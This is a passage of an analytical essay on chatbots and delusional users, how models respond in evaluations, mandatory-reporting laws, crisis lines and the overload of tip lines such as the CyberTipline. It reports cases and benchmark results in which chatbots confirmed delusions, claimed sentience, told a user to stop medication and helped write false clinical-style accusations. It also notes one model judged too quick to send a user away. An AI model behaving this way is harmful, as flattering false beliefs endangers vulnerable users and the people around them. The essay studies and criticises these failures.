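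The US Federal Trade Commission received seven complaints alleging that chatbots had caused or amplified delusions and paranoia, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. In one, a mother said ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents.

Contacting an agency can make a false belief harder to abandon. Before 15 May, Brooks could have dropped his theory with little embarrassment. After that, he had put his name to it with the police and his own profession, and he had something new to explain every day that he got no answer. He told Michigan Public (2026) that the shame contributed to his suicidal thoughts. His openness did help at least one other person. A man named James, who believed he had to rescue his chatbot, recognised his own experience in a newspaper story about Brooks.

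A single mistaken email takes an agency a few minutes to handle. But officials have long been able to dismiss many hopeless reports by how they look, and a chatbot can give nonsense the headings, vocabulary and confident tone of a professional disclosure. Someone may have to test the claim to find out that it is baseless. Officials who tire of testing such claims could also miss a genuine warning from an amateur.

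### How often models confirm delusions

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, ran 4,200 simulated conversations with six models. The simulated users became steadily more distressed over 16 turns, and each had one version with a delusion and one without. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5 per cent of turns. The larger of two Llama models did so in 41 per cent, and three smaller open models did so in 53 to 61 per cent.

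The weaker models could recognise distress when asked to assess it, but often failed to act on it. Once users began to talk of harming themselves or others, OLMo-3-7B pointed them towards help at least once in 66 per cent of conversations without a delusion, but in only 22 per cent of those with one. Long runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer such interventions when the user was delusional, but not when the user was merely distressed. GPT-5.5 scored well, but none of the simulated users thought that somebody was persecuting them, so it may not do as well with a man who believes his neighbours are following him.

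*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts from the real chats of 18 people who had been through a delusional episode. The researchers had each model write the next reply, and counted replies that endorsed a delusion, claimed sentience, overstated the chatbot's abilities or talked of awakening and emergence. The original chatbots had done at least one of these things at an average rate of 86 per cent. The rate was 16 per cent for GPT-5.4, 64 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70 per cent for a version of Grok 4.20. These rates are far higher than in everyday use because the researchers chose excerpts that were harmful.

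Adding 350 earlier messages to a conversation raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts from 30 to 41 per cent. A short test may therefore underestimate how often a model fails people who use it for hours a day. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than those studied, and nobody should assume they are better until they have been tested in long conversations.

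A model can also infer illness too quickly. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The user starts with stress and questions about online privacy and gradually comes to believe that he is a target of surveillance and manipulation.

| Models | First day they treated it as a possible mental health problem | First day they advised him to cut down or stop using the chatbot |
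|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 5 and 6 | 7 |
| Two versions of GPT-5.1 | 7 and 14 | Never |
| Six others, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 to 26 | 21 to 29; one never did |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | Never |

A model can send a user away too early. By the third day, the user had said only that he'd slept badly, kept thinking about being watched through his devices, and wondered whether companies could track people closely enough to influence them. Companies do track people closely, and many sane people lose sleep over it. Sterna and colleagues criticise Haiku 4.5 for sending him away before trying to inform or reassure him. Each model went through the script only once, so the timing might differ in another run.

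### When the alarming claim is true

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports describing her as abusive and dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). No court has ruled on her claims. If she had told a chatbot that a man was using AI to convince everyone she knew that she was mentally ill, it would have sounded like a textbook delusion of persecution. A chatbot that suggested she see a psychiatrist would have been repeating what he was saying about her.

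How strange a story sounds is therefore a poor test of its truth. The AI can do better by asking what the user has seen or heard directly and separating that from what they have concluded. Suppose a woman writes that her former husband is tracking her phone and has recruited the neighbours to spy on her. When the AI asks what she has noticed, she says that he has been outside her office three times this week, that her battery runs down quickly and that the neighbours look at her oddly.

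His appearances outside the office are enough reason for the AI to recommend that she contact the police or a stalking service, regardless of how he knew where she was. The phone's battery could be old, or the phone could have spyware on it. A domestic abuse service can help her check the phone without alerting him, and she should contact the service from a device he has never had access to. The AI has no reason to agree that the neighbours are spying, but it doesn't need to argue with her about it.

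Clinicians take a similar approach with patients who have psychosis. Aquilina and colleagues call it non-collusive empathy. The clinician acknowledges the fear without endorsing the belief, and guides the person towards coping, safety and professional support. In an example from *AI Psychosis* (2026), a simulated user can't stop imagining a café that seems to exist somewhere already. GPT-5, given instructions designed to avoid reinforcing such beliefs, acknowledges that the image is appealing and suggests treating it as one idea among others, without assuming it means anything.

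In a case like Brooks's, the AI also has to identify which claims came from itself. Brooks had seen some code run and print text on his screen. Nearly everything else, including the broken keys and the threat to the banks, came from ChatGPT. An honest AI would have told him so and proposed a test that didn't depend on the chatbot, such as asking a cryptographer to encrypt a message with a key that neither he nor ChatGPT had seen. People find real flaws in encryption, and someone who passed that test would have good reason to contact a security agency. If he wanted to write to one before trying the test, the AI could have helped him draft a short message that said which parts came from a chatbot, and warned him that getting no reply wouldn't show whether he was right.

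When nobody is in immediate danger, the AI should usually suggest talking to a trusted person or a clinician before contacting an agency. University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* warns that people who discuss paranoid ideas only with a chatbot may end up worse off than they would have without it. After one visit, Brooks's brother saw that something was wrong. But the user should choose the person, because a controlling husband may already have told a user's relatives that she is unstable. An adviser at a domestic abuse service is then safer than her sister-in-law.

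The order changes when someone is in immediate danger. A man who has barricaded himself in with a knife because he thinks killers are outside needs help at once, even if no one is there. The AI should urge him to put the knife out of reach, call the emergency number, say that he is frightened and has a knife in the house, and ask for a mental health crisis team if there is one. Taylor's death is a reason to tell the dispatcher about the illness as well as the weapon.

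Aquilina and colleagues had the weaker models decide whether a user was delusional before choosing how to respond. Combining this assessment with guidance on how to reply reduced how often the models confirmed delusions, but the assessments were unreliable. One model wrongly labelled 62 per cent of the messages from distressed users without delusions, and another missed 80 per cent of the delusional messages. Asking users what they saw, and who else has seen it, is useful whether or not they are delusional.

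## Whether reporting duties protect people or deter them from seeking help

Even a system that always recognised danger could do harm by reporting it. A woman may stop telling her doctor about her husband's violence because the doctor would have to call the police, and her husband may be angrier after the police leave. Supporters of reporting duties reply that abusers rely on people not reporting them, and that a small child can't get help unless an adult reports the abuse. American states began requiring doctors to report abuse in the 1960s, so researchers have had time to look for both effects.

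### What reporting laws require

Every American state requires some people to report suspected child abuse. Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023), a federal guide to state laws, lists about 46 states that name particular professions, most often health workers, teachers and social workers. Six states include computer technicians. In about 17 states, anyone who suspects abuse must report it. Elsewhere, a neighbour may report but doesn't have to.

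England has no general legal duty to report child abuse and has relied on official guidance instead, as Family Law's *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse in England moves forward* (2026) explains. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will introduce a legal duty to report child sexual abuse.

| | Typical American state | England's new duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Named professions; in about 17 states, everyone | Adults who work or volunteer with children |
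| What they must report | Abuse or neglect of any kind | Sexual offences against children |
| What triggers the duty | Suspecting abuse, or having reason to | Witnessing it, hearing of it from the child or the abuser, or coming across an image or recording |
| Penalty for silence | Usually a misdemeanour, with a possible fine or jail term | A possible ban from working with children |
| Protection for the reporter | Immunity for reports in good faith | The report breaches no duty of confidence |

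A mandated reporter in the United States has to pass on the facts behind a suspicion but doesn't have to prove it. Professionals disagree widely about how much suspicion is enough. In 2005 Benjamin Levi and Georgia Brown published a survey that asked 1,249 paediatricians in Pennsylvania how likely abuse had to be before a suspicion was "reasonable". About a third chose a figure between 10 and 35 per cent, while 15 per cent wanted at least 75 per cent. Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, compared American paediatricians with German ones, who work without a mandatory reporting law. They concluded that doctors' inconsistencies influenced reporting more than legislation did. An AI company that told its reviewers to act on "reasonable suspicion" should expect their thresholds to vary in a similar way.

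Mandated reporters face harsher penalties for failing to report than for reporting in error. Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Penalties for Failure to Report and False Reporting of Child Abuse* (2019) lists about 49 states that punish mandated reporters who knowingly fail to report. Where the reporting laws specify a sentence, jail terms range from 30 days to five years and fines from $300 to $10,000. Most states also punish knowingly false reports, but federal law requires states to protect anyone who makes a mistaken report in good faith. A nurse therefore risks very little by reporting a family on thin grounds but risks jail by knowingly failing to report. If the report is wrong, the family goes through a needless investigation. Neilson's objection to Canada's Bill C-34 is based on the same imbalance.

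England's ministers tried to avoid this. They explain in the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that criminal penalties for failing to report could have a "chilling effect" on people who volunteer with children. They reserved prison, for up to seven years, for anyone who deliberately obstructs a report. The Act also lets a person delay a report for up to seven days if making it would endanger the child, and lets ministers exempt services that help children more by staying confidential. An AI company could adopt a similar safeguard to the rule on delays by checking, before it makes a referral, whether a police visit would put somebody at risk.

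Some campaigners think the duty is too narrow because a bruise or a sudden change in behaviour doesn't trigger it. Thirtyone:eight (2025), a Christian safeguarding charity, argued while the bill was in Parliament that reasonable grounds for suspicion should be enough. The duty's application to clergy is also disputed. Premier Christian News' *New law says clergy 'not legally bound to report' disclosures of abuse* reports that hearing confession falls outside the duty because the law doesn't class it as work with children, although the Home Office says there is no religious exemption for people who do such work. The duty is not yet in force. Jones (2026), in the ministerial written answer *Offences against Children*, expected it to start at least 12 months after Royal Assent, which means spring 2027 at the earliest.

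The English duty falls on a "person aged 18 or over", so a chatbot can't owe it. If a fourteen-year-old says that her uncle is abusing her, a teacher will have to report it but a chatbot will not. Schools Week's *New legal duty on school staff to report child sexual abuse* notes that the government's consultation raised concerns about young people who want to discuss sexual abuse in confidence. Some of them may choose a chatbot for that reason. The chatbot should tell the girl which adults and helplines could help, and that a teacher would have to pass on what she told them about the abuse.

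### Abuse that came to light through reports

The best argument for a reporting duty is the record of adults who knew about abuse and did nothing. Over seven years, England's Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse heard from many victims who had told a responsible adult, but nobody had informed the authorities. Some abusers kept their access to children even though senior people knew the danger. Institutions often stayed silent to protect their reputations, and AI companies have the same motive. The Home Office's 2025 assessment of the new law's likely effects, *Mandatory Reporting Duty for Child Sexual Abuse*, starts from the inquiry's findings.

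Babies depend more than anyone on other people to report abuse. According to *Physical abuse of young children reported by medical professionals* (2026), infants are more likely to die from physical abuse than children of any other age. In the United States in 2023, maltreatment killed 24 infants in every 100,000, and 42 per cent of those deaths involved physical abuse. Reporting duties can't deter babies from seeking help, because babies don't seek it themselves, but they may deter a violent parent from taking a baby to hospital.

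In 2009 Western Australia began requiring doctors, nurses, teachers and police to report suspected child sexual abuse. Ben Mathews, Xing Ju Lee and Rosana Norman (2016) found that reports from these groups rose from an average of 662 a year before the law to 2,448 a year after it. The number that investigators confirmed roughly doubled, from 160 to 327.

The law seems to have exposed a great deal of hidden abuse, but the extra reports were less likely to lead to confirmed cases. Before the law, about one report in four did. The extra 1,786 reports a year brought 167 extra confirmed cases, or about one in eleven. The study covers one state and has no comparison group, and training and publicity came with the law, so the duty itself may not explain the whole increase. A confirmed case also doesn't show that the child was safer afterwards.

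Extending the duty to everyone seems to achieve much less. Grace Ho, Deborah Gross and Amie Bettencourt (2017) compared American states with and without a universal duty, using national records of physical-abuse reports from 2013. States with a universal duty did not have higher rates of confirmed reports, and each report was less likely to be confirmed. The study covers only one year, and states with universal duties differ from others in many ways, including how they investigate reports and what they count as confirmed. Still, if the legal duty had led ordinary people to report many hidden cases, the rate of confirmed reports should have been higher.

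This result is a reason not to have chatbots recommend a report whenever a user mentions a child they are worried about, because most users have no training and may have seen very little. But some users have a legal duty to report. For example, Texas law requires a woman who sees cigarette burns on the arms of the boy next door to report them. If she tells a chatbot about the burns, it should tell her that the law requires her to report them.

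Mandated reporters' own accounts are more negative than the statistics. Jill McTavish and colleagues (2017) reviewed 42 interview and focus-group studies covering 1,088 mandated reporters in several countries. Most of the published articles described bad experiences with the process. Reporters told of agencies that did nothing, families that broke off contact, and children who suffered worse violence after the report, though some also described reports that had helped. People remember the cases that went wrong, so we can't use the review to estimate how often reports do harm. But these experiences help explain why people don't always report when the law requires it. *Factors that inhibit reporting of child maltreatment among dental health personnel* (Hokstad, Virtej and Brattabø, 2025) reviews research on dental staff, who often fail to report suspected abuse even though they are required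 to.

A teacher who reports can at least check on the child the next morning and call the agency again if nothing has changed. A content reviewer at an AI company usually has no further contact with the family, especially if the company has banned the account.

### Homicide after duty-to-warn laws

Justice Clark predicted in his *Tarasoff* opinion that a duty on therapists would increase violence, because dangerous patients would avoid treatment. Edwards (2014) tested this in *Doing Their Duty*, using crime statistics from American states, which adopted different versions of the rule in different years. His fixed-effects model compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between states. He found that a mandatory duty to warn raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5 per cent. The result held when he changed the model and ran checks designed to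 expose a false finding. He suggested that patients had forgone treatment that would have prevented violence.

A 5 per cent rise is surprisingly large. In a state with 100 killings a year, it would mean five more by people whom therapy would otherwise have stopped, yet most killers are not in therapy and were never likely to be. Many states adopted their rules in the 1980s and 1990s, when the crack trade was pushing up homicide in different places at different times. A fixed-effects model can't remove the effect of a local crime wave that coincides with a new law. A notorious killing might also prompt both a lawsuit and a statute. We can't tell from the homicide figures whether any killer had avoided a therapist because of the duty.

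Surveys of therapists are closer to the supposed cause, but therapists can't describe the patients who never came to them. Daniel Givelber, William Bowers and Carolyn Blitch surveyed nearly 3,000 therapists and published the results in 1984. Many of the therapists believed that *Tarasoff* required them to warn the victim, although the final ruling required only reasonable care. So patients may have been reacting to what their therapist thought the law was, or to something they had seen on television.

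Edwards's result is a good reason to test for deterrence before imposing a duty on AI companies, but it doesn't justify applying his 5 per cent figure to chatbots. His explanation depends on patients losing treatment that works. A user who stops confiding in a chatbot may lose a calming influence or one that was making him angrier, and nobody has measured which is more common among dangerous users. He can also switch to another chatbot in a minute, whereas a patient can't avoid the duty by changing therapists if every therapist in the state has it.

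### Survivors who avoided asking for help

The most direct evidence of deterrence comes from people with violent partners. Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, analysed answers from 2,462 adults who filled in a survey while waiting for an advocate on the National Domestic Violence Hotline's online chat in spring 2015. Thirty-five per cent said they had at some time not asked someone for help because they feared that person would have to report it. They most often avoided relatives and friends, followed closely by doctors and therapists. Many feared losing their children or the partner's income. One feared that the partner "would go to jail and get out and kill me".

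About 190 of the respondents said that someone had reported what they shared. Just over half of them said the report had made things much worse, and fewer than 2 per cent said much better. In their written answers, some described partners who became more violent after the police left, and others described losing their children to the state. The few positive accounts of the police came from white women, while some women of colour described being arrested themselves.

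These figures probably exaggerate how often reports fail, because a survivor whom a report had freed from a violent partner would have had less reason to contact a hotline in 2015. Only about 40 per cent of those invited took the survey, and it didn't establish whether the law had required each report or how similar survivors fared without one. Lippy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only a small share of survivors opposed mandatory reporting outright, although nearly two in five would have been less likely to go to a shelter if they had known that it would report them.

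Warnings about reporting also affected what people disclosed. About 15 per cent of the respondents, 341 people, had turned to someone who warned them that what they said would have to be reported. Of these, 61 per cent changed what they shared. When asked how, about a third of those who changed their account described withholding or misrepresenting things, and nearly a quarter stopped seeking help from that person or from anyone. Only 2.5 per cent used the warning to trigger a report on purpose. Companies should explain their chatbots' referral policies openly, but they can expect some frightened users to say less as a result.

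Lippy and colleagues studied reports that took the decision away from the survivor. A survivor who is urged to report still decides for herself, so the harm they found is a reason to prefer urging to company referral, and only a weak reason not to urge. Using data from a national crime survey, Min Xie and James Lynch (2017) found that victims of partner violence were less likely to be attacked again if the police were told or if they used victim services. Arrest made little difference. People who call the police may differ from those who don't, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that police contact usually makes things worse.

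Experiments on arrest have also had mixed results. In Milwaukee in the late 1980s, about 1,200 people suspected of minor partner violence were randomly assigned to be arrested or warned. Lawrence Sherman and Heather Harris reported 23 years later that victims were 64 per cent more likely to have died, from any cause, if their partner had been arrested rather than warned. Nearly all of the difference was among Black victims. Few of the deaths were killings, and nobody knows why an arrest would have such an effect so many years later. A pooled analysis of five similar experiments found that arrest modestly reduced repeat violence.

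Teenagers have less control than adults over what happens after they seek help. *It Would've Been So Beautiful* (2026), on adolescents who have survived sexual assault, points out that mandatory reporting laws require professionals to report child abuse whether or not the young person wants them to. States differ on whether every sexual assault of a minor counts as child abuse, and professionals in the same state interpret the rules differently, so a chatbot that tells a sixteen-year-old "a nurse will keep this private" may be wrong.

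### How crisis lines decide to send help

Crisis lines regularly have to weigh a caller's safety against the caller's consent. Counsellors on 988, the American suicide line, ask callers directly whether they are thinking of suicide, how they would do it and whether they have the means. If the danger seems immediate, the counsellor looks for the least intrusive step the caller will accept, such as giving the pills to a flatmate or letting a friend come over. The caller may also agree to an ambulance or a mobile crisis team, which usually includes a mental health worker. Counsellors send emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when the caller appears to be about to die and can't or won't help to prevent it.

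The line's administrators say that fewer than 2 per cent of contacts involve emergency services, and some of those callers agree to it. Callers at the highest risk are less likely to agree. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2016) examined 491 calls to eight American centres from people whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. Counsellors worked with the caller on a way to stay safe in 76 per cent of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 25 per cent. The study relied on the counsellors' own reports, so it can't show how many callers would have lived without the visit.

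Some crisis lines limit or rule out calling the emergency services without the caller's consent, even as a last resort. Samaritans in Britain leaves the decision to the caller, even when the caller intends to die, with narrow exceptions. Trans Lifeline, an American line staffed by trans people, doesn't call the emergency services without consent, because many of its callers are afraid of the police.

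An ambulance can save someone who has swallowed a lethal dose and passed out, and a rule that always required consent would let some of these people die. But researchers have no reliable count of the lives saved by ambulances sent without consent, because they can't ethically withhold ambulances at random or tell which survivors would have put the pills away if no ambulance had come.

Lost trust is also hard to measure. Nev Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 young people who had been involuntarily hospitalised for psychiatric care, by various routes. Most said it had damaged their trust in care, and some had since hidden suicidal thoughts from clinicians. Forty interviews can't establish how common this is among callers, but someone who has learned to hide suicidal thoughts will be harder to help the next time.

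A chatbot can do most of what a 988 counsellor does, but an AI company is much less able to send emergency services as a last resort. The counsellor is still talking to the caller, so she can hear his speech slur, or call off the ambulance if his sister arrives. A company reviewer may read the messages hours later, and the address on the user's account may be two years out of date.

### What is known about welfare checks

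When someone asks the authorities to check on a person in distress, armed police officers often respond. No American agency publishes a national count of these welfare checks, so nobody can calculate the risk of injury or death per visit. Most probably end without violence, but the *Washington Post* identified 178 people whom police shot and killed between 2019 and 2021 after someone called to get them help. These cases included suicidal people and welfare checks.

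Ayobami Laniyonu and Phillip Atiba Goff (2021) studied nine American police forces and estimated that people with serious mental illness were 11.6 times as likely as others to experience police force, and 10.7 times as likely to be injured. The study covered all kinds of police contact and relied on officers' judgement of who was ill. People in crisis also meet the police more often, so the ratios can't show how dangerous a single police visit is.

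In June 2020 Denver began sending a mental health clinician and a paramedic, instead of police, to some emergency calls in part of the city. Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne (2022) found that reports of the minor offences the programme targeted fell by 34 per cent in the areas it served. Dispatchers did not use these teams for calls involving weapons or violence, so the study doesn't show what would happen if clinicians went to the most dangerous calls without police. In England, many police forces now decline welfare calls unless there is a crime or an immediate threat to life. A user who follows a chatbot's advice to ring the police about a depressed friend may therefore be told to ring the health service.

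### When calling the police can endanger the user

Suppose a woman writes that her husband beat her last night and that he checks her phone. If the chatbot urges her to call the police, he may find the call in the log, or answer when an officer rings back. If the officers come and leave without him, she is alone with a man who knows she called. The chatbot should first ask whether he is nearby or can see the conversation. It can then suggest that she contact a domestic abuse service from a friend's phone. *From Mandatory Reporting to Mandatory Supporting*, in which the American campaign group Futures Without Violence argues against compulsory medical reporting, recommends advocates who can explain a survivor's options and help her plan for her safety if she reports.

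The chatbot should press the woman harder to reach an advocate today if her husband has ever choked her. Nancy Glass and colleagues (2008) found that women whose partners had previously strangled them had about seven times the odds of becoming homicide victims, and she may not know about this risk. If he is attacking her now, the chatbot should still tell her to call the emergency number first.

Some people also avoid asking for help because they or their partner might be deported. A small number of respondents to Lippy and colleagues' survey, mostly people of colour, gave this reason. The fear can be well founded, because American police called to a fight sometimes arrest both people, and the fingerprints of anyone they book into jail normally reach the immigration authorities. But a report can also help, because the United States offers a visa to victims of some serious crimes who assist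 the police. If a user lacks legal immigration status and nobody is in immediate danger, the chatbot should suggest an immigration lawyer or a domestic abuse service with legal staff before the police. It should never promise that the local police won't pass on the user's details, since practice varies between forces.

Someone in a mental health crisis may be safest without police. Suppose a man writes that his brother hasn't slept for four days and thinks the radio is talking to him, but is calm and has no weapon. The man could call a crisis line, ask for a mobile crisis team, or drive his brother to hospital if he is willing to go. Some places have no mobile crisis team, or none at night. An overdose still requires an ambulance, even if police come with it, and if the person has a weapon or threatens someone else, there may be no alternative to calling the police.

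In some countries, going to the police can put a victim in danger. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 punishes sex between men with life imprisonment. It also required people to report suspected offences until the country's Constitutional Court struck down that duty in 2024. Until then, a reporting duty written like those that protect children was a means of persecution. If a gay man in Kampala writes that blackmailers he met through a dating app have beaten him, a chatbot that urges him to call the police could send him to prison. He needs somewhere safe to stay tonight, a doctor he trusts, and a lawyer from a local human-rights group who can tell him whether any report is safe.

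Company referrals to the police carry the same risk, and the user gets no chance to refuse. Reviewers in California may see only a credible threat in a dissident's angry message about an officer who tortured him. Before they pass the message to the police in his country, they need to know how those police treat dissidents.

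## What happens to tip lines when reports multiply

A report can reach the right agency, describe a real danger and still achieve nothing. Supporters of a duty to warn tend to assume that more reports will lead to more rescues, while critics argue that every weak report takes up time that could be spent on a strong one.

Most tips go through four steps. Staff record the tip (intake) and decide whether it deserves a response (screening). The tip then goes to the office that covers the place and the type of crime (routing), where an officer or caseworker looks into it (investigation). Intake takes minutes, while an investigation can take months. An agency that gets twice as many tips can often keep answering the phone, but it will screen less carefully or investigate a smaller share of cases.

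### The call about the Parkland gunman

On 5 January 2018, someone close to Nikolas Cruz, 19, called the FBI's public tip line. According to the bureau's statement in ABC13's *FBI failed to investigate tip on school shooter*, the caller described Cruz's guns, desire to kill people, erratic behaviour and disturbing posts, and said he might carry out a school shooting. Under the FBI's rules, staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and passed it to the Miami field office, but they did not. Forty days after the call, Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida.

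The FBI had received an earlier tip about an online comment in which a "Nikolas Cruz" said he was going to be "a professional school shooter". MPR News' *FBI says it failed to investigate tip on Florida suspect* (2018) reports that the bureau looked into the comment but did not identify who wrote it. A senior FBI official later told senators that the employee who took the January call had found this earlier tip and discussed the matter with a supervisor before closing it. When the matter was closed, the two had a full name, an account from someone who knew him, and a second warning from a stranger.

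The FBI's tip line received an average of 2,101 calls a day in 2017. The FBI blamed a failure to follow its rules, not the workload, so Parkland doesn't prove that volume makes agencies miss good tips. But people who take thousands of calls that lead to nothing may start to expect the next one to be the same. If chatbots persuade more people to call the FBI, its staff will take more of those calls.

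### How child-abuse hotlines narrow down their reports

American child protection agencies publish the fullest figures on what happens to tips. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026) gives the federal estimate that these agencies received 4.365 million referrals in fiscal 2024 and "screened in" 47.1 per cent of them, meaning that a caseworker investigated or offered the family some other response. CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026) has a lower total of about 4.09 million, probably because some states don't report the referrals they reject. Both give 2,058,720 screened-in reports.

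Agencies reject a referral if it describes nothing the law counts as abuse, has too little information to find the family, or belongs with another agency. A better-informed caller could often have avoided these problems.

Most investigations don't confirm abuse. According to HHS, the US health department, about 3.1 million children received a response in fiscal 2023, and agencies found 546,159 of them, or roughly one in six, to be victims. An unconfirmed report may still be true. A caseworker may believe a child but lack the evidence state law requires, and families in unconfirmed cases often come back to the agency's attention later.

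Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise* reports that referrals rose for two years while confirmed cases fell. Rejected referrals overtook accepted ones in 2022, and the gap widened in 2023. States attribute this partly to changes in mandated reporters' behavior and partly to more consistent screening, so the extra referrals were not necessarily worse than the earlier ones.

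Professionals such as teachers and police officers made more than 70 per cent of the referrals that agencies accepted in 2023. Most chatbot users are not such professionals, so hotlines would probably reject a larger share of the reports that a chatbot encouraged.

### The CyberTipline

The CyberTipline is the closest existing model for a system in which AI companies report their users. Since 2024, section 2258A of the federal criminal code has required companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement as well as abuse images. Online enticement is when an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the non-profit at issue in the *Ackerman* case.

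NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year. Companies sent all but about 170,000 of them, and five companies sent more than three-quarters of the total. NCMEC identified more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

NCMEC tries to work out where the suspect and the child are, then sends the report to police in that country. In the United States it often goes to one of 61 regional task forces, where an officer decides whether to investigate. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 66 people about this process, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers, and staff at NCMEC and the online companies. One detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, or about eight every working day. Finding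 out which police force has jurisdiction over a single report can take several subpoenas.

Estimates of what share of reports to the task forces lead to an arrest range from 5 to 7.6 per cent. One officer estimated that 3.8 per cent of the 2022 reports in his state led to the rescue of a child or to contact with a child who was being blackmailed with sexual images. Many of the people Grossman and colleagues interviewed thought the system was extremely valuable and wanted to repair it.

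Officers had too many reports, and they also had trouble telling which to open first. Two reports may each describe a person who uploaded one illegal image, with nothing in either to show that one leads nowhere and the other leads to a man who is abusing a child at home. One report about a single image led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. A former police officer told the researchers that officers used to have time to follow up single-image reports, but now often don't.

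Reports can also fail because a company leaves a box on the form blank. Ticking the box shows that an employee has looked at the file. If it is blank, *Ackerman* bars NCMEC from opening the file before passing the report to American police. The police may also need a warrant, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that officers could not open files that nobody at the company had viewed. An officer may spend days getting a warrant and then find a widely shared, tasteless joke. Companies can tick another box to mark a file as a likely meme, but they often don't.

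NCMEC could have told companies which boxes on the report form matter most, but it was reluctant to put this advice in writing because defence lawyers might have argued that the companies were following government instructions, which would turn their searches into government searches. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* suggests that a different non-profit publish the advice. Van Dort's central tip line for violent threats would probably face the same problem.

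Delay also destroyed evidence. When Grossman and colleagues did their interviews, companies had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and it was often gone by the time an officer asked for more. Congress extended the period to a year in 2024.

### A million false reports from one company

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of images and videos from the public web before using them to train its AI models. Software flagged 1,098,047 files as possible child abuse material, and Amazon reported all of them to NCMEC. Amazon says its staff later reviewed the files and found that 99.6 per cent were false alarms. It confirmed 4,376 and withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports.

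Amazon's software scanned billions of files and wrongly flagged fewer than one harmless file in a thousand, like the hypothetical filter that looked for attackers among a chatbot's users. But real abuse material was so rare in the data that only one report in 250 was correct.

Even the correct reports did little to help the police, because none of the million contained usable information about an offender or a victim. Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not be actionable, and had set up a separate channel so that they wouldn't dilute its other reports. The separate channel was sensible, but reviewing the files before reporting them would have been better.

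The reports also misled people who were trying to understand the problem. Amazon and its subsidiaries made 64,195 reports in 2024, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). When the number jumped, NCMEC counted the new reports as related to generative AI. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, describes how its researcher puzzled over the figures, which neither the press nor NCMEC had explained. Readers could easily have taken the figures as evidence of a wave of AI-generated abuse images. Excluding Amazon's scans, NCMEC received more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of people possessing, making or trying to make such images.

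Other AI companies have sent reports that police could not use. NCMEC lists 12 companies, including xAI and the chatbot maker Character Technologies, more than half of whose 2025 reports lacked enough information to show where the offence had happened. It says that reports from xAI and Amazon's AI division improved markedly in early 2026. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* points out that American law doesn't require a company to include any particular detail. A company can therefore comply by sending a report that nobody can act on.

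### Why penalties for silence can make reports useless

In March 2026, New Mexico officials testified at a trial that many of the tips they received from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, were "trash". *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that the company's head of child safety policy blamed the federal reporting law. That explanation suits Meta, but staff elsewhere have described the same pressure. An employee at a company that had only recently begun reporting told Grossman and colleagues, "It's best to over-report, that's what we think", and asked them whether that was right.

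In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts explains why this happens with a model of banks, which must tell the government about customers who may be laundering money. The model depends on three features of the American system. The government fines a bank for failing to report a crime but not for reporting an innocent customer. The bank can never be sure that a transfer is clean. And a short report can't convey everything the bank knows, so the government mostly learns only whether the bank reported the customer.

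In simplified form, a bank that wants to keep its costs down will report a transfer when

q × d × F > c

Here q is the chance that the transfer is criminal, given what the bank has seen, and d is the chance that the government will uncover an unreported crime. F is the fine for not reporting, and c is the cost of reporting.

Suppose one transfer in a hundred is criminal and the bank's checks classify 90 per cent of both criminal and innocent transfers correctly. A transfer that looks suspicious then has about a one in 12 chance of being criminal, and one that looks clean about one in 900. Suppose also that each report costs the bank $50 and the government uncovers a tenth of unreported crimes. Ignoring the cost of the checks, a fine of just over $6,000 is enough to make the bank report the suspicious transfers. Above $446,000, the bank saves money by reporting the clean ones too.

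At that point the government learns nothing from the reports, because one in 100 reported transfers is criminal, the same rate investigators would have assumed without them. Takáts's main result is that reporting everything is exactly as uninformative as reporting nothing. In his model, as the fine increases, the number of successful prosecutions first rises and then falls back to where it started.

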